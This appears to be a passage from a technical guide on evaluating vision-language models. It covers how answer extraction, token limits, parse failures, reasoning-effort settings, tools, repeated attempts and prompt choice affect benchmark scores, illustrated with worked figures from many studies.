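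OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning did best of the spring 2026 models tested, passing 26.5% of the tasks. It met 76.6% of the individual criteria, so many of its failures were near misses. The tasks most like few-shot prompts ask the model to infer a pattern from examples, such as how to classify leaves or crystals. There are only 21 of these tasks, of which GPT-5.4 passed five (23.8%) and Kimi-K2.5 passed none.

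On a subset of 24 tasks, removing the teaching material cut GPT-5.4's pass rate from 37.5% to zero. A test of learning in context should produce such a drop, but the researchers partly ensured it by revising or dropping tasks that a model could solve without the material. GPT-5.4 still met 41.4% of the individual criteria without it, so a benchmark that gave partial credit would reward much that the model had not learned from the prompt.

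A model that fails may still be able to learn the rule. When the researchers described the relevant details of the test image in words, without giving the answer, the pass rate on the subset rose from 37.5% to 62.5%. It rose to 75% when they also put the teaching material into words. Many of the original failures had come from misreading the images, which also causes errors in written rationales.

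### What a few-shot gain measures

Suppose a model scores 50% without examples and 70% with 16. The evaluator should first state the answer format and list the options in the zero-shot prompt, then rescore both sets of replies with a method that accepts equivalent answers. If the zero-shot score rises to 69%, the examples mostly helped the model format its answers. The few-shot score may still be a better estimate of the model's ability than the original 50%, because parse failures had hidden correct answers, but the gain is not evidence that the model learned the task from the examples.

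If most of the gap remains, the next step is to shuffle the answers and blank out the example images. A few-shot score measures learning from context when the question can't be answered without the examples and the gain depends on correct pairs of images and answers. The arithmetic task in TrueMICL comes close to meeting these conditions, since text-only examples added 5 points and examples with images added 54. The test questions should also differ enough from the examples that copying the answer from the most similar example would fail.

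With the three-legged peacock, the examples led the models to count the legs instead of relying on what they knew about the species. This fits neither description, because the zero-shot prompt already gave the format and the models could count a few legs without examples. An estimate of the best achievable accuracy should include this gain, but reporting it as accuracy in ordinary use assumes that users supply 16 solved examples with their photographs.

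## Reading and scoring the answer under each setting

A scoring program can only credit an answer that it finds, so worked examples can raise a score just by showing a model how to phrase its reply. The method of extracting the answer can therefore matter as much as the prompt. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction methods to the same replies from the text model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Accuracy was 90.4% when the method took the last number in each reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a special marker, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for certain phrases and equals signs.

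### Four readouts

Take the earlier geometry question, where the correct answer is C (144). The quickest readout compares the probabilities of the option letters. The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the prompt. The program looks up A, B, C, D and E, ignores all other tokens, and picks

the letter *a* with the highest *P*(*a* | *I*, *p*, *q*),

where *I* is the image, *p* the instruction and *q* the question. The model never writes a reply.

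A second readout compares the likelihood of each option's full text. The program appends "90" to the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then does the same for "120", "144" and the others. Longer options would tend to lose because they have more tokens, so the program usually divides by the number of tokens *n*:

score(*o*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*o*_t | prompt and earlier tokens of *o*).

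Parsing works on a written reply instead, taking the letter from a box or from a last line such as "Answer: C".

Finally, a second model can act as a judge. Kancheti and colleagues gave a small text model each reply and the list of options, but not the correct answer. The judge had to return the letter of the chosen option, or 0 if the reply made no clear choice. If a reply named several options, the last clear one counted. When they rescored one model's replies with GPT-4o as the judge, the two judges agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Messier replies from another model might produce more disagreement.

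| Readout | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probabilities | Direct answers, with or without solved examples | The model would have started its reply with something other than a letter |
| Likelihood of the full option text | Direct answers from models not trained to follow instructions | The wording of an option affects its score |
| Parsing a written line | Direct answers and rationales | The model gives the right answer in an unexpected form |
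| Judge model | Open-ended answers and replies in varied formats | The judge misreads the reply or accepts a wrong answer |

The first two readouts need token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

Whichever readout an evaluator chooses, the program must score the output that the prompt specifies. If the evaluator prompts the model for a rationale and then a letter, the program must score the letter that comes after the rationale.

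A model asked for a letter may not start its reply with one. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the written answer on MMLU, the text-only exam. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by letter probability but 41.0% by written answer. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the gap was 20.6 points for one small model, Gemma-7b-Inst, and only 0.4 for another, Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2. These models are outdated, but an evaluator can repeat the comparison on any model that provides probabilities.

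An example of the answer format in the prompt can also influence the answer. In one test in *My Answer is C*, the prompt used "Answer: C" as the example, and the letter readout was C about 85% of the time. MMMU-Pro avoids this by using a placeholder instead of a real letter.

### Asking for reasoning but scoring the next token

*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026) studies a scoring shortcut. The evaluator adds "Let me think step by step." to the end of the prompt, but the program compares the option letters as candidates for the next token, before the model has written any reasoning.

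The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 4,241 ScienceQA test questions, of which 2,017 include an image. When the prompt ended after the options, the letter readout gave an accuracy of 80.76%. Adding the sentence cut this to 45.48%, and the model chose the first option on about 94% of questions. It did so almost as often after the researchers shuffled the options, so the content of the first option hardly mattered. Over half of the questions have only two options, and always choosing the first would have scored 40.0% on the shuffled versions, compared with the model's average of 45.8%.

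The added sentence might have made the model lose the answer, or the letter readout might have failed to find it. To tell which, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the correct option from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They trained one probe for each prompt on separate ScienceQA questions. With the added sentence, the probe was right on 78.94% of the test questions, 33.5 points more than the letter readout. Without it, the probe was right on 84.27%, only 3.5 points more than the readout. The model's internal state therefore still contained most of the information needed to recover the answer when the sentence was added.

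A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also let the model write the rationale and then parsed its final choice. Accuracy rose to 75.24%, and the share of first-option answers fell to 42%. In a third experiment, they retrained only the last step of the model, which converts the internal state into token probabilities. Accuracy with the added sentence rose from 45.48% to 70.90%, while accuracy without it barely changed. All three results suggest that the readout is the main problem.

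Adding a promise to think step by step can lead to wrong answers when a program compares only the probabilities of the option letters, because a word such as "First" or "The" is a more natural continuation of that promise than a bare letter. On the image questions, the added sentence reduced the letters' combined probability about 14-fold, to 1.5 in a billion. The program then picks the letter with the largest of these tiny probabilities. In one example, the correct answer, C, had 90% of the probability shared among the options before the sentence was added, but afterward A had 98%. The model still reached C when it could write out its reasoning.

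The wording of the request matters too. "Let's think step by step." gave 49.2%, while "Reasoning:" gave 77.2%. The loss also varied by model and benchmark. The AI2D benchmark in the table contains questions about school science diagrams.

| Benchmark | Model | Prompt ends after options | Step-by-step sentence added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 28.5% | −54.0 |
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.0% | 46.7% | −32.3 |
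| ScienceQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.8% | 45.5% | −35.3 |
| ScienceQA, image questions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.1% | 58.1% | −22.0 |
| ScienceQA, image questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.1% | 63.1% | −3.1 |
| MMMU, ten subjects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.9% | 31.8% | −16.1 |
| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 99.1% | +5.8 |

On AI2D, the 7B model's share of first-option answers rose from 24% to 95%, which explains why its accuracy fell almost to chance. The gain on MMBench is unexplained, and the near-perfect score is suspicious because the same readout fails elsewhere. The correct option may have come first in most of the MMBench questions, which could be tested by shuffling the options. Li and colleagues do not report the share of first-option answers for MMBench.

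Switching to the likelihood of the full option text did not solve the problem. On ScienceQA it gave 52.3% without the added sentence and 55.4% with it, so the sentence now appeared to help slightly. But both scores are far below the 80.8% from letter probabilities, so this is a poor way to read the model's answers whatever the prompt.

The simplest remedy is to parse the final line after the model finishes its rationale. An evaluator who needs letter probabilities can either leave out the request for reasoning or use the two-pass method of Kojima and colleagues, which prompts for the answer only after the rationale.

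### When the program can't read a reply

Letting the model write its rationale still left it 5.5 points below direct answering on ScienceQA. This looks like the cost of reasoning in words, but the program found no answer in 215 of the 4,241 replies, and Li and colleagues counted these parse failures as wrong. To see how much they matter, let *C* be the number of correct replies, *U* the number of unreadable ones and *N* the total. The evaluator can compute

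- *C*/*N*, which counts unreadable replies as wrong;
- *C*/(*N* − *U*), which drops them;
- (*C* + *U*)/*N*, which assumes that all of them were right.

Here *C* is about 3,191. The study also reports results for the image questions, where 121 replies were unreadable, so subtraction gives approximate figures for the text-only questions.

| | All questions | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
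| Direct answer | 80.8% | 83.5% | 78.3% |
| Rationale, unreadable replies wrong | 75.2% | 80.6% | 70.4% |
| Rationale, unreadable replies dropped | 79.3% | 85.8% | 73.5% |
| Rationale, unreadable replies all right | 80.3% | 86.6% | 74.6% |

Over all questions, the rationale scored 5.5 points below direct answering, but only 1.5 points below when the unreadable replies are dropped, so formatting could account for most of the gap. On the image questions, if at least 58 of the 121 unreadable replies contained the right answer, the rationale did as well as direct answering or better. On the text-only questions, the rationale scored at least 3.7 points lower however the unreadable replies are counted.

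Dropping unreadable replies can bias the comparison, because a model may be more likely to ramble or depart from the format on hard questions. A fairer comparison uses only the questions with readable replies under both instructions. Marking the 215 replies by hand would be better still.

Replies from leading models now seldom fail to parse, but the failure rate depends on the task as well as the model. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of how models explain their use of images and text, 0.2% of completed replies from GPT-5.6 and 0.1% from Claude Sonnet 5 failed to parse on one dataset. The rate for the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 3.5% on that dataset and 17.7% on another.

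A high average rate of readable answers can hide one model's formatting problems. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, found readable answers in an average of 99.3% of replies from proprietary models and 95.1% from open ones, and concluded that formatting was not a meaningful source of failures. But the rate for Llama-4-Maverick was only 77.1%, so formatting could have lowered that model's score by up to 23 points.

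A more lenient rule can recover many of these replies. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark on exploring spaces, 602 of Kimi-VL's replies contained an answer but lacked a required field. Accepting them raised one of the model's scores from 6.5 to 33.1. The researchers applied the same rule to every model, since leniency towards only one would bias the ranking.

Other replies contain an answer that matches none of the options. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that Gemma-3 sometimes gave a value it had calculated instead of an option letter. On a set of hard science questions, a small Gemma-3 model scored 35.9% with such replies counted as wrong and 38.6% with them excluded. If the value matches an option, a judge or a better parser can give credit. If it matches none, the model has probably made a mistake, and excluding the reply would inflate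 its score.

### Replies that run out of tokens

A low token limit can hide far more answers than a strict parser does. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the same GSM8K problems under several token limits and changed nothing else.

| Limit on new tokens | Replies that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

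The right token limit depends on the setting. When Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them, leaving none for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. An evaluator can find a suitable limit by raising it on development questions until the score stops improving.

If a share *τ* of replies reaches the limit, then

accuracy = (1 − *τ*) × *A*(finished) + *τ* × *A*(cut off).

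In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a text model limited to 512 tokens got 99.0% of its finished GSM8K replies right, but only 31.8% of those cut off. The 99.0% can't be taken as the model's accuracy without a limit, because problems that need long replies tend to be harder.

*You Only Think Once* (2026) shows how large this error can be on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams. The small model Qwen3.5-2B finished its reasoning on 64.5% of the problems and got 62.2% of those right, so its accuracy is about 40% if unfinished replies count as wrong. Raising the limit to as many as 80,000 tokens let most unfinished replies in the study finish, but fewer than a quarter ended with the right answer. At that rate, the 2B model would gain less than 9 percentage points. The model was stuck in some of its long replies, and raising the limit would not have fixed those.

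If many replies are unfinished even with a high length limit, the score is hard to compare with others. *Seeking in Space* scores such replies as unanswered and leaves a result out of its ranking if truncation or overlong context affects more than 15% of replies. This is sensible, but a rate just below the threshold could still change a score by several points.

### Instructions that make a model break down

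Some models stop giving usable replies when the instruction differs from those in their training. The reasoning model GThinker averaged 62.5% on the spatial benchmarks of Kancheti and colleagues with its own reasoning prompt, but 39.4% with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. In the example they show, GThinker wrote an opening tag and then line breaks until it reached the token limit. The scores of the other seven reasoning models trained from the same backbone changed by less than 2 points.

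This 23-point drop doesn't measure how much reasoning helps GThinker. If 37% of its replies had been unreadable and its accuracy on the rest had stayed at 62.5%, the score would have fallen by the same amount. A fair test of direct answering needs a prompt the model can follow.

VILA-1.5-40B seems to have had the opposite problem on MMMU-Pro, struggling with the format when it had to write a rationale. Yue and colleagues reported the better score from two prompts, so format trouble under one prompt did not lower the reported score, but trouble under both could. On the version with questions shown as screenshots, VILA's better score was only 14.1%, compared with 35.9% on the same questions in ordinary text and 12.4% for random guessing. The model may have been unable to read the screenshots, or it may have failed to follow the format under both prompts. A few trivially easy questions in the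 same layout would help to tell which.

These failures differ from a real loss of visual information, where the model gives a clear answer based on a false description of the image.

### Taking the options away

An evaluator can avoid option letters by asking an open question and having a judge compare the reply with the correct answer. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* while building the DatBench benchmark suite. They tested 27 models with about 1 to 10 billion parameters on AI2D, with and without the options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%, and the model with the highest multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points. Their summary gives the drop as "up to 35%", although the average fell by 37 points.

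Lucky guesses account for less than 8 of the 37 points. AI2D questions have four options, so by the earlier formula for blind guessing, a score of 77.6% means the model knew about 70% of the answers. Recognising the right answer in a list is also easier than producing it, and a model can often rule out some of the options.

But some of the drop may come from the change in how answers are collected and scored. An option such as "producer" shows how specific the answer should be, while a model given an open question about the same diagram might reasonably answer "plant" or "grass". The judge, a version of Qwen3-30B, had to decide whether such answers meant the same as the correct one. Joshi and colleagues kept the options for questions that make no sense without them, such as those beginning "Which of the following", and rotated the options as MMBench does. Marking a sample of the rejected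 answers by hand would show how many were correct but differently worded.

The open format reflects ordinary use better than multiple choice does, because people rarely supply a list of possible answers. But scores from the two formats can't be ranked together.

### A suspiciously low MMMU score

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude scored 32.4% on MMMU zero-shot and 36.7% with a rationale. The zero-shot score is only about 6 points above the score from always choosing the most frequent option on the validation questions, so Claude appears to have little knowledge of the material.

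This is partly because the model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. The sample was probably small too. All six MMMU scores reported for Claude match a whole number of correct answers out of 210, which would be seven questions for each of MMMU's 30 subjects. If so, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, and the gain from the rationale is nine questions.

The setup may also have lowered the score. The model answered at a fairly high temperature of 0.8. The rationale prompt asked for a last line beginning "Final answer:", but the paper gives neither the zero-shot prompt nor the rule for extracting answers. If answers could not be extracted from some zero-shot replies, the rationale prompt could have raised the score just by fixing the format.

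Another model's score in the same experiment makes this more plausible. InternVL2.5-8B scored 39.5%, while Yue and colleagues reported 51.2% on the MMMU validation questions for its predecessor, InternVL2-8B. A newer version should not normally be 12 points worse, and chance would seldom produce such a gap on a sample of 210 questions. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 61.0% in the experiment, so the setup did not ruin every model's results.

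The 32.4% score is therefore weak evidence of what Claude 3 Haiku could do, and no evidence about later Claude models. The setup probably lowered the score, but we would need the raw replies to know by how much. Ahmadpour and colleagues could answer much of this question by publishing the number of parse failures under each prompt.

### Symptoms and checks

- If one option gets far more answers than it should, shuffle the options and run the test again. Also check that the program isn't scoring a letter before the model has finished reasoning.
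- If the option letters have almost no combined probability, generate full replies to 100 questions and compare the written answers with those from the letter readout.
- If a score is near or below chance, or well below that of an older version of the model, read at least 20 raw replies before interpreting it.
- If one instruction produces more unreadable replies than the other, compute the score with those replies counted as wrong, dropped and counted as right. A conclusion that changes between the three needs marking by hand.
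- If more than about 1% of replies reach the token limit, raise it. If they still don't finish, look for repeated text and report the share.
- If replies are empty or repetitive under one instruction only, try the prompt that the model's makers recommend.
- If two extraction rules give different scores, mark 100 replies by hand, choose the rule that agrees best and apply it to every model.
- If a model seems unable to follow the format, tell it the correct answer and ask it to return that answer in the required form. Any failure on this test is a formatting problem.
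- If a score falls sharply when the options are removed, check by hand a sample of the answers that the judge rejected.

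## Testing models that reason without being asked

Changing the instruction may make very little difference with a reasoning model. The model often reasons in text the user never sees, so a request to answer directly may only shorten the visible reply.

Jin and colleagues give an example from their question about overlapping map regions. When asked for a direct answer, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, an early reasoning model from Google, returned only the letter A in a box. When asked to reason, it compared the maps one at a time and correctly chose C. The first reply alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned before answering.

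### Settings outside the prompt

Developers usually let evaluators control reasoning through the software interface instead of the prompt. A thinking switch turns reasoning on or off. An effort level, such as low, medium, high or max, guides how much the model reasons without fixing the exact amount. A token budget caps the tokens used, sometimes for the reasoning alone and sometimes for the reasoning and the answer together. A shared cap can leave no tokens for the answer, as in Verma's test with a 256-token limit.

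Accuracy now depends on both the prompt *p* and the effort *e*, so we can write it as *A*(*m*, *p*, *e*) for a model *m*. If the model has a thinking switch, the evaluator can run both prompts with the switch on and off. Suppose that with thinking off, a model scores 60% when answering directly and 68% with a rationale, and that with thinking on, it scores 70% with either prompt. Reasoning adds 8 to 10 points on this benchmark, but an evaluator who tested the model only with thinking on would conclude that it makes no difference, because the model was already reasoning under both prompts.

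Many providers report how many reasoning tokens they charged for, even when they hide the reasoning text. If that number is above zero in the "direct" run, the run did not test direct answering. Without a token count, response times give a rough idea of whether the model reasoned before answering.

### A column headed "Non-CoT"

Kancheti and colleagues label GPT-5's spatial scores "CoT" and "Non-CoT", and take the slightly lower CoT score as a sign that reasoning in words hurts the model. But the plain prompt used for the Non-CoT score did not forbid reasoning, so GPT-5 may have reasoned there too. They report a temperature and a token limit for their tests, but not the reasoning effort set for GPT-5.

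Unless the researchers set the reasoning effort to its minimum, GPT-5 probably reasoned in hidden text for both columns. The difference of 0.65 points would then measure the effect of asking for a visible rationale in addition to the hidden one, and would be only weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs without reasoning. "Plain prompt, effort not set" would be a more accurate heading than "Non-CoT".

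The heading is also doubtful for open reasoning models, but anyone with their raw replies can check it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average score barely differed between prompts, at 65.4% when asked to reason and 66.1% with the plain prompt, but its scores on individual benchmarks differed more. The plain prompt raised its score on BLINK, a set of about 1,900 visual questions, from 59.1% to 66.7%, and lowered its score on the much smaller SpatialBench from 67.9% to 62.9%. The prompt clearly had an effect on BLINK, and comparing the lengths of the replies would show whether the model reasoned less or only formatted its answers differently.

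### Reasoning models and their backbones

Some reasoning models have no switch to turn reasoning off, so researchers compare them with the models they were trained from. Jin and colleagues did this for five open reasoning models and one commercial one, using the same 12 kinds of task as in their test of rationales. The open models were two sizes of VL-Rethinker and two of MM-Eureka, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL, and QVQ-72B-Preview, trained from Qwen2-VL. The commercial model was Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

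The open models improved only slightly on average. Jin and colleagues suspect this is because they were trained mainly on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The Gemini model improved substantially across the reasoning tasks, with its largest reported gain, 24.7%, on algorithmic puzzles. There were 200 of these puzzles, so a difference between two scores should be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which 24.7 is not. The figure may be a relative gain, or the researchers may have left out some replies. If it is relative, a model that started at 50% would have gained about 12 percentage points.

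Comparing a reasoning model with its backbone also measures more than the effect of reasoning. Training changes the model's parameters, so the two models may differ in how well they read images or follow a format. Their prompts can differ too, since Jin and colleagues kept a model's own prompt where it had one. A rationale alone raised ordinary models' accuracy in mathematics by about 6 points, so a reasoning model that beats its backbone's direct-answer score by that much may be no better than the backbone with a step-by-step prompt. The next section covers Kancheti and colleagues' results for eight open reasoning models, which were weaker still.

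Switching a model's thinking on and off gives a cleaner test because the parameters stay the same. The result still applies only to that model as trained, and the model may do badly with thinking off because it had little training in answering that way.

### More attempts instead of longer reasoning

An evaluator can also use more computation by having the model answer several times. Ahmadpour and colleagues tried several methods on MathVista. In "best of N", the model writes several rationales and a scoring method, such as a second model acting as a verifier, picks the answer. In self-consistency, the evaluator takes the most common answer. In self-refinement, the model criticises its own answer and revises it until it finds nothing more to fix or reaches a limit.

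| Model | One rationale | Best of N | Majority vote | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Mulberry-8B | 62.1% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 57.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0% | 66.4% | 73.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 73.0% |

All these scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 211, so the sample was probably that small, and differences of a few points mean little. With self-refinement, Qwen2.5-VL got only four fewer answers right. The gains from voting are more convincing for the three open models, which each got 18 to 22 more answers right. The paper concludes overall that external verification helps open models most reliably, but on MathVista voting helped all three more. A fifth method, beam search, builds the rationale step by step and keeps the most promising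 partial versions. Every model scored lower with beam search than with a single rationale.

A little arithmetic shows why voting can help so much. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%,

counting only cases where at least two attempts are right. Some of this gain only removes noise that the evaluator introduced, since Ahmadpour and colleagues sampled at a fairly high temperature. Voting does nothing when the model misreads the image in the same way each time. This may be one reason why they found only small gains on perception-focused benchmarks.

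These models are now outdated, but their scores show why a report needs to state the number of attempts. Qwen2.5-VL's 79.6% used several replies per question, so it can't be compared with another model's score from one reply. A best-of-N score with an external verifier also depends partly on the verifier's quality.

### Extra reasoning on easy visual questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model is shown a row of coffee mugs and has to say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the models answer in a single turn, without tools.

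The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They also solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. A drop of this kind is easy to underestimate. If a model is right with probability *p* on each attempt and its errors are independent, then

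P(at least one of four right) = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and P(all four right) = *p*⁴.

For *p* = 97%, the first is almost exactly 100% and the second is 89%. Using four attempts can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which rule the evaluator applies.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved accuracy far less on visual perception tasks than on text and symbolic tasks. An evaluator who raises the effort level should therefore expect more improvement on a word puzzle than on the neon sign.

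The 73% depends on how many of the prompts are visual, though, so it is not a general rate of visual errors. The researchers also kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the benchmark concentrates on known weaknesses. The smaller benefit from extra reasoning is more informative and agrees with what Ahmadpour and colleagues found with much older models.

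Tools could change this result because they let a model re-examine the image as well as write more. When Jin and colleagues covered the critical part of an image, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the covered region, found too little detail there and declined to answer. But models do not always use tools well. GPT-4.1, prompted to use tools, tended to choose text-based ones such as calculators over those that could have helped it examine the image.

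### Reporting effort, tools and attempts

Reports on the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models often put the effort level in brackets after the model's name. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) gives 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 (max) and 54% for Gemini 4 Carbon (high). Each model produces documents from drawings, scans and other visual files, and can run code, search the web, open web pages and view images over as many as 250 turns. Another model, GPT-6 Luna at medium effort, grades the results. These scores measure how well a model works with a set of tools, which is very different from answering one question about a picture.

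Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on scientific images, which models can work on with code and image-inspection tools. Each model tries every task three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon (high), was right all three times on 103 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra (max) on 101. Gemini's 103 tasks are 64% of the total, which matches its headline score, so reading that score as single-attempt accuracy would underestimate the model.

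The effort level also affects what a comparison with people shows. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra at low effort correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as left and right, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. These gaps are approximate because the people and models answered different subsets. Low effort strengthens the evidence that the model can do better than people, since more effort would probably not have lowered its score by much. But low effort would weaken evidence that a model can't match people, so a higher level would be worth trying on FlowBench-Sim, the benchmark's other part, where people did better than all the base models.

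Tools can affect scores as much as reasoning effort does. LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists DeepSeek's own scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at maximum effort on Humanity's Last Exam as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. Another entry for the same exam records automatic thinking, no tools, a limit of one million tokens and the model that graded the answers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test of structural mechanics, includes a table of the reasoning settings for its 13 models, which is good practice even in a study that doesn't focus on prompting.

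A usable entry might read: "high effort, no tools, one attempt, limit of 64,000 tokens, average of 5,200 reasoning tokens." The average matters because the same effort level can produce very different amounts of reasoning on different benchmarks. Papers should also name the mode when a model has more than one. For instance, GPT-5.4 achieved its leading score on MMCL-Bench in its extended-reasoning mode.

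### What to hold equal

An evaluator comparing two reasoning models must also decide what equal treatment means. In this invented example, Model X costs $10 per million tokens and Model Y costs $2. Each cell gives the average tokens per question, the cost of 1,000 questions and the accuracy.

| Effort label | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 tokens, $5, 62% | 2,000 tokens, $4, 66% |
| Medium | 2,000 tokens, $20, 68% | 8,000 tokens, $16, 70% |
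| High | 8,000 tokens, $80, 71% | 32,000 tokens, $64, 74% |

Y scores higher than X at every effort label. With equal token counts, X scores 2 points higher at 2,000 tokens and 1 point higher at 8,000. Y scores higher at a cost of up to $20, and its maximum score is also higher.

Testing models at the same reasoning-effort label is easy and matches what people see in a product's menu, but each developer decides what its labels mean. In VIALS-AA, no other tested model beats Gemini 4 Carbon (high) or GPT-6 Astra (max) on score and cost together. Astra scored slightly lower than Gemini, so its "max" run must have cost less per task than Gemini's "high" run. Models at the same label can also work differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at max, scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

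Comparing models at equal token counts suits research on training methods, particularly when two models share a backbone and each token takes the same computation. It is less meaningful for unrelated models, because they may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and each token takes more computation in a larger model. Enforcing equality with a hard limit also penalises a model that has learned to reason at length. It is better to run each model at several effort levels and compare points where the average token counts are similar.

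Someone buying a model will usually care most about how models compare at equal cost, which can include the cost of tools and repeated attempts. But this comparison can become outdated overnight, because a price reflects the seller's business decisions as well as the computation. The price of an open model also depends on who hosts it.

Comparing each model's best score suits tests for dangerous abilities, but for other purposes it can favour whichever developer offers the most expensive setting. In VIALS-AA, the cost per task varied nearly 100-fold across models. The highest effort level does not always give the best score, so an evaluator looking for a model's maximum score should test lower levels too.

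If resources allow, the most informative result is a curve of accuracy against cost or tokens for each model. If one model's curve is above the other's throughout, that model is more accurate at any matched budget. If the curves cross, the evaluator can report the budget at which they do, and readers can compare the models at the budget that fits their use.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A model may have reasoned even if its reasoning-token count is zero, because it does a lot of computation before producing its first token and may complete several steps of a problem during that computation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) finds that the ability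 to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

A direct-answer test with thinking switched off measures accuracy without written reasoning. As models improve, their direct scores on diagrams may rise because they can do more algebra without writing it out, even if they read the diagrams no better. The gap between scores with and without written reasoning may shrink for the same reason, so a smaller gap would not show that the questions had stopped requiring reasoning.

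An evaluator can estimate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out by repeating the earlier test that supplies the visual facts as text, with thinking off. For the geometry question, the prompt would state that the angles x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 add up to 180 degrees, ask for x and allow only a number in the reply. If the model answers 144 but gets the original question wrong under the same settings, it probably misread the figure. If it fails on the text version too, it can't do the algebra without writing it out, and its direct score on the original question is poor evidence about its vision. Problems with two, four and eight steps would show roughly how many steps each model can handle this way.

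## Giving every model the same prompt or each its best

An evaluator comparing a reasoning model with its backbone, or any models on a leaderboard, can give them all the same prompt or tune one for each. People defend each rule as the fair one, and the choice sometimes changes which model scores highest.

### Eight reasoning models and one backbone

Kancheti and colleagues report that seven of eight open reasoning models failed to beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of all eight, on their spatial benchmarks. For that count, they asked the reasoning models for a rationale and put a plain question to the backbone. But they also ran the other combinations, so the count can be repeated under other rules. If *m* is a reasoning model and *b* the backbone, then

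lead = *A*(*m*, *p*_m) − *A*(*b*, *p*_b),

where *p*_m and *p*_b are the prompts that the two models get. The first two columns of numbers below are average accuracies in percent. The last three give the lead over the backbone, in points, under three rules for choosing the prompts.

| Model | Rationale | Plain | Rationales for all | Plain prompt for the backbone only | Better prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
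| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 59.68 | 62.68 | | | |
| GThinker | 62.52 | 39.38 | +2.84 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88 | 47.84 | −12.80 | −15.80 | −14.84 |
| ViGoRL | 60.68 | 62.52 | +1.00 | −2.00 | −0.16 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99 | 62.18 | +1.31 | −1.69 | −0.50 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 62.85 | +3.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86 | 59.60 | −0.82 | −3.82 | −3.08 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11 | 62.60 | +1.43 | −1.57 | −0.08 |
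| ThinkLite | 62.61 | 62.74 | +2.93 | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| **Models ahead of the backbone** | | | **6 of 8** | **1 of 8** | **2 of 8** |

All three counts are correct, but they answer different questions. Six of eight is the answer for someone who needs to see the reasoning, perhaps because an inspector has to check it, and wants to know whether the extra training improved it. One of eight is the answer for someone who already puts plain questions to the backbone and is thinking of switching to a reasoning model, used as its makers intended. Two of eight tells a user who is free to choose either prompt how many of the reasoning models can reach a higher score than the backbone can. (Plain questions for everyone would also give two of eight, and the same two models.)

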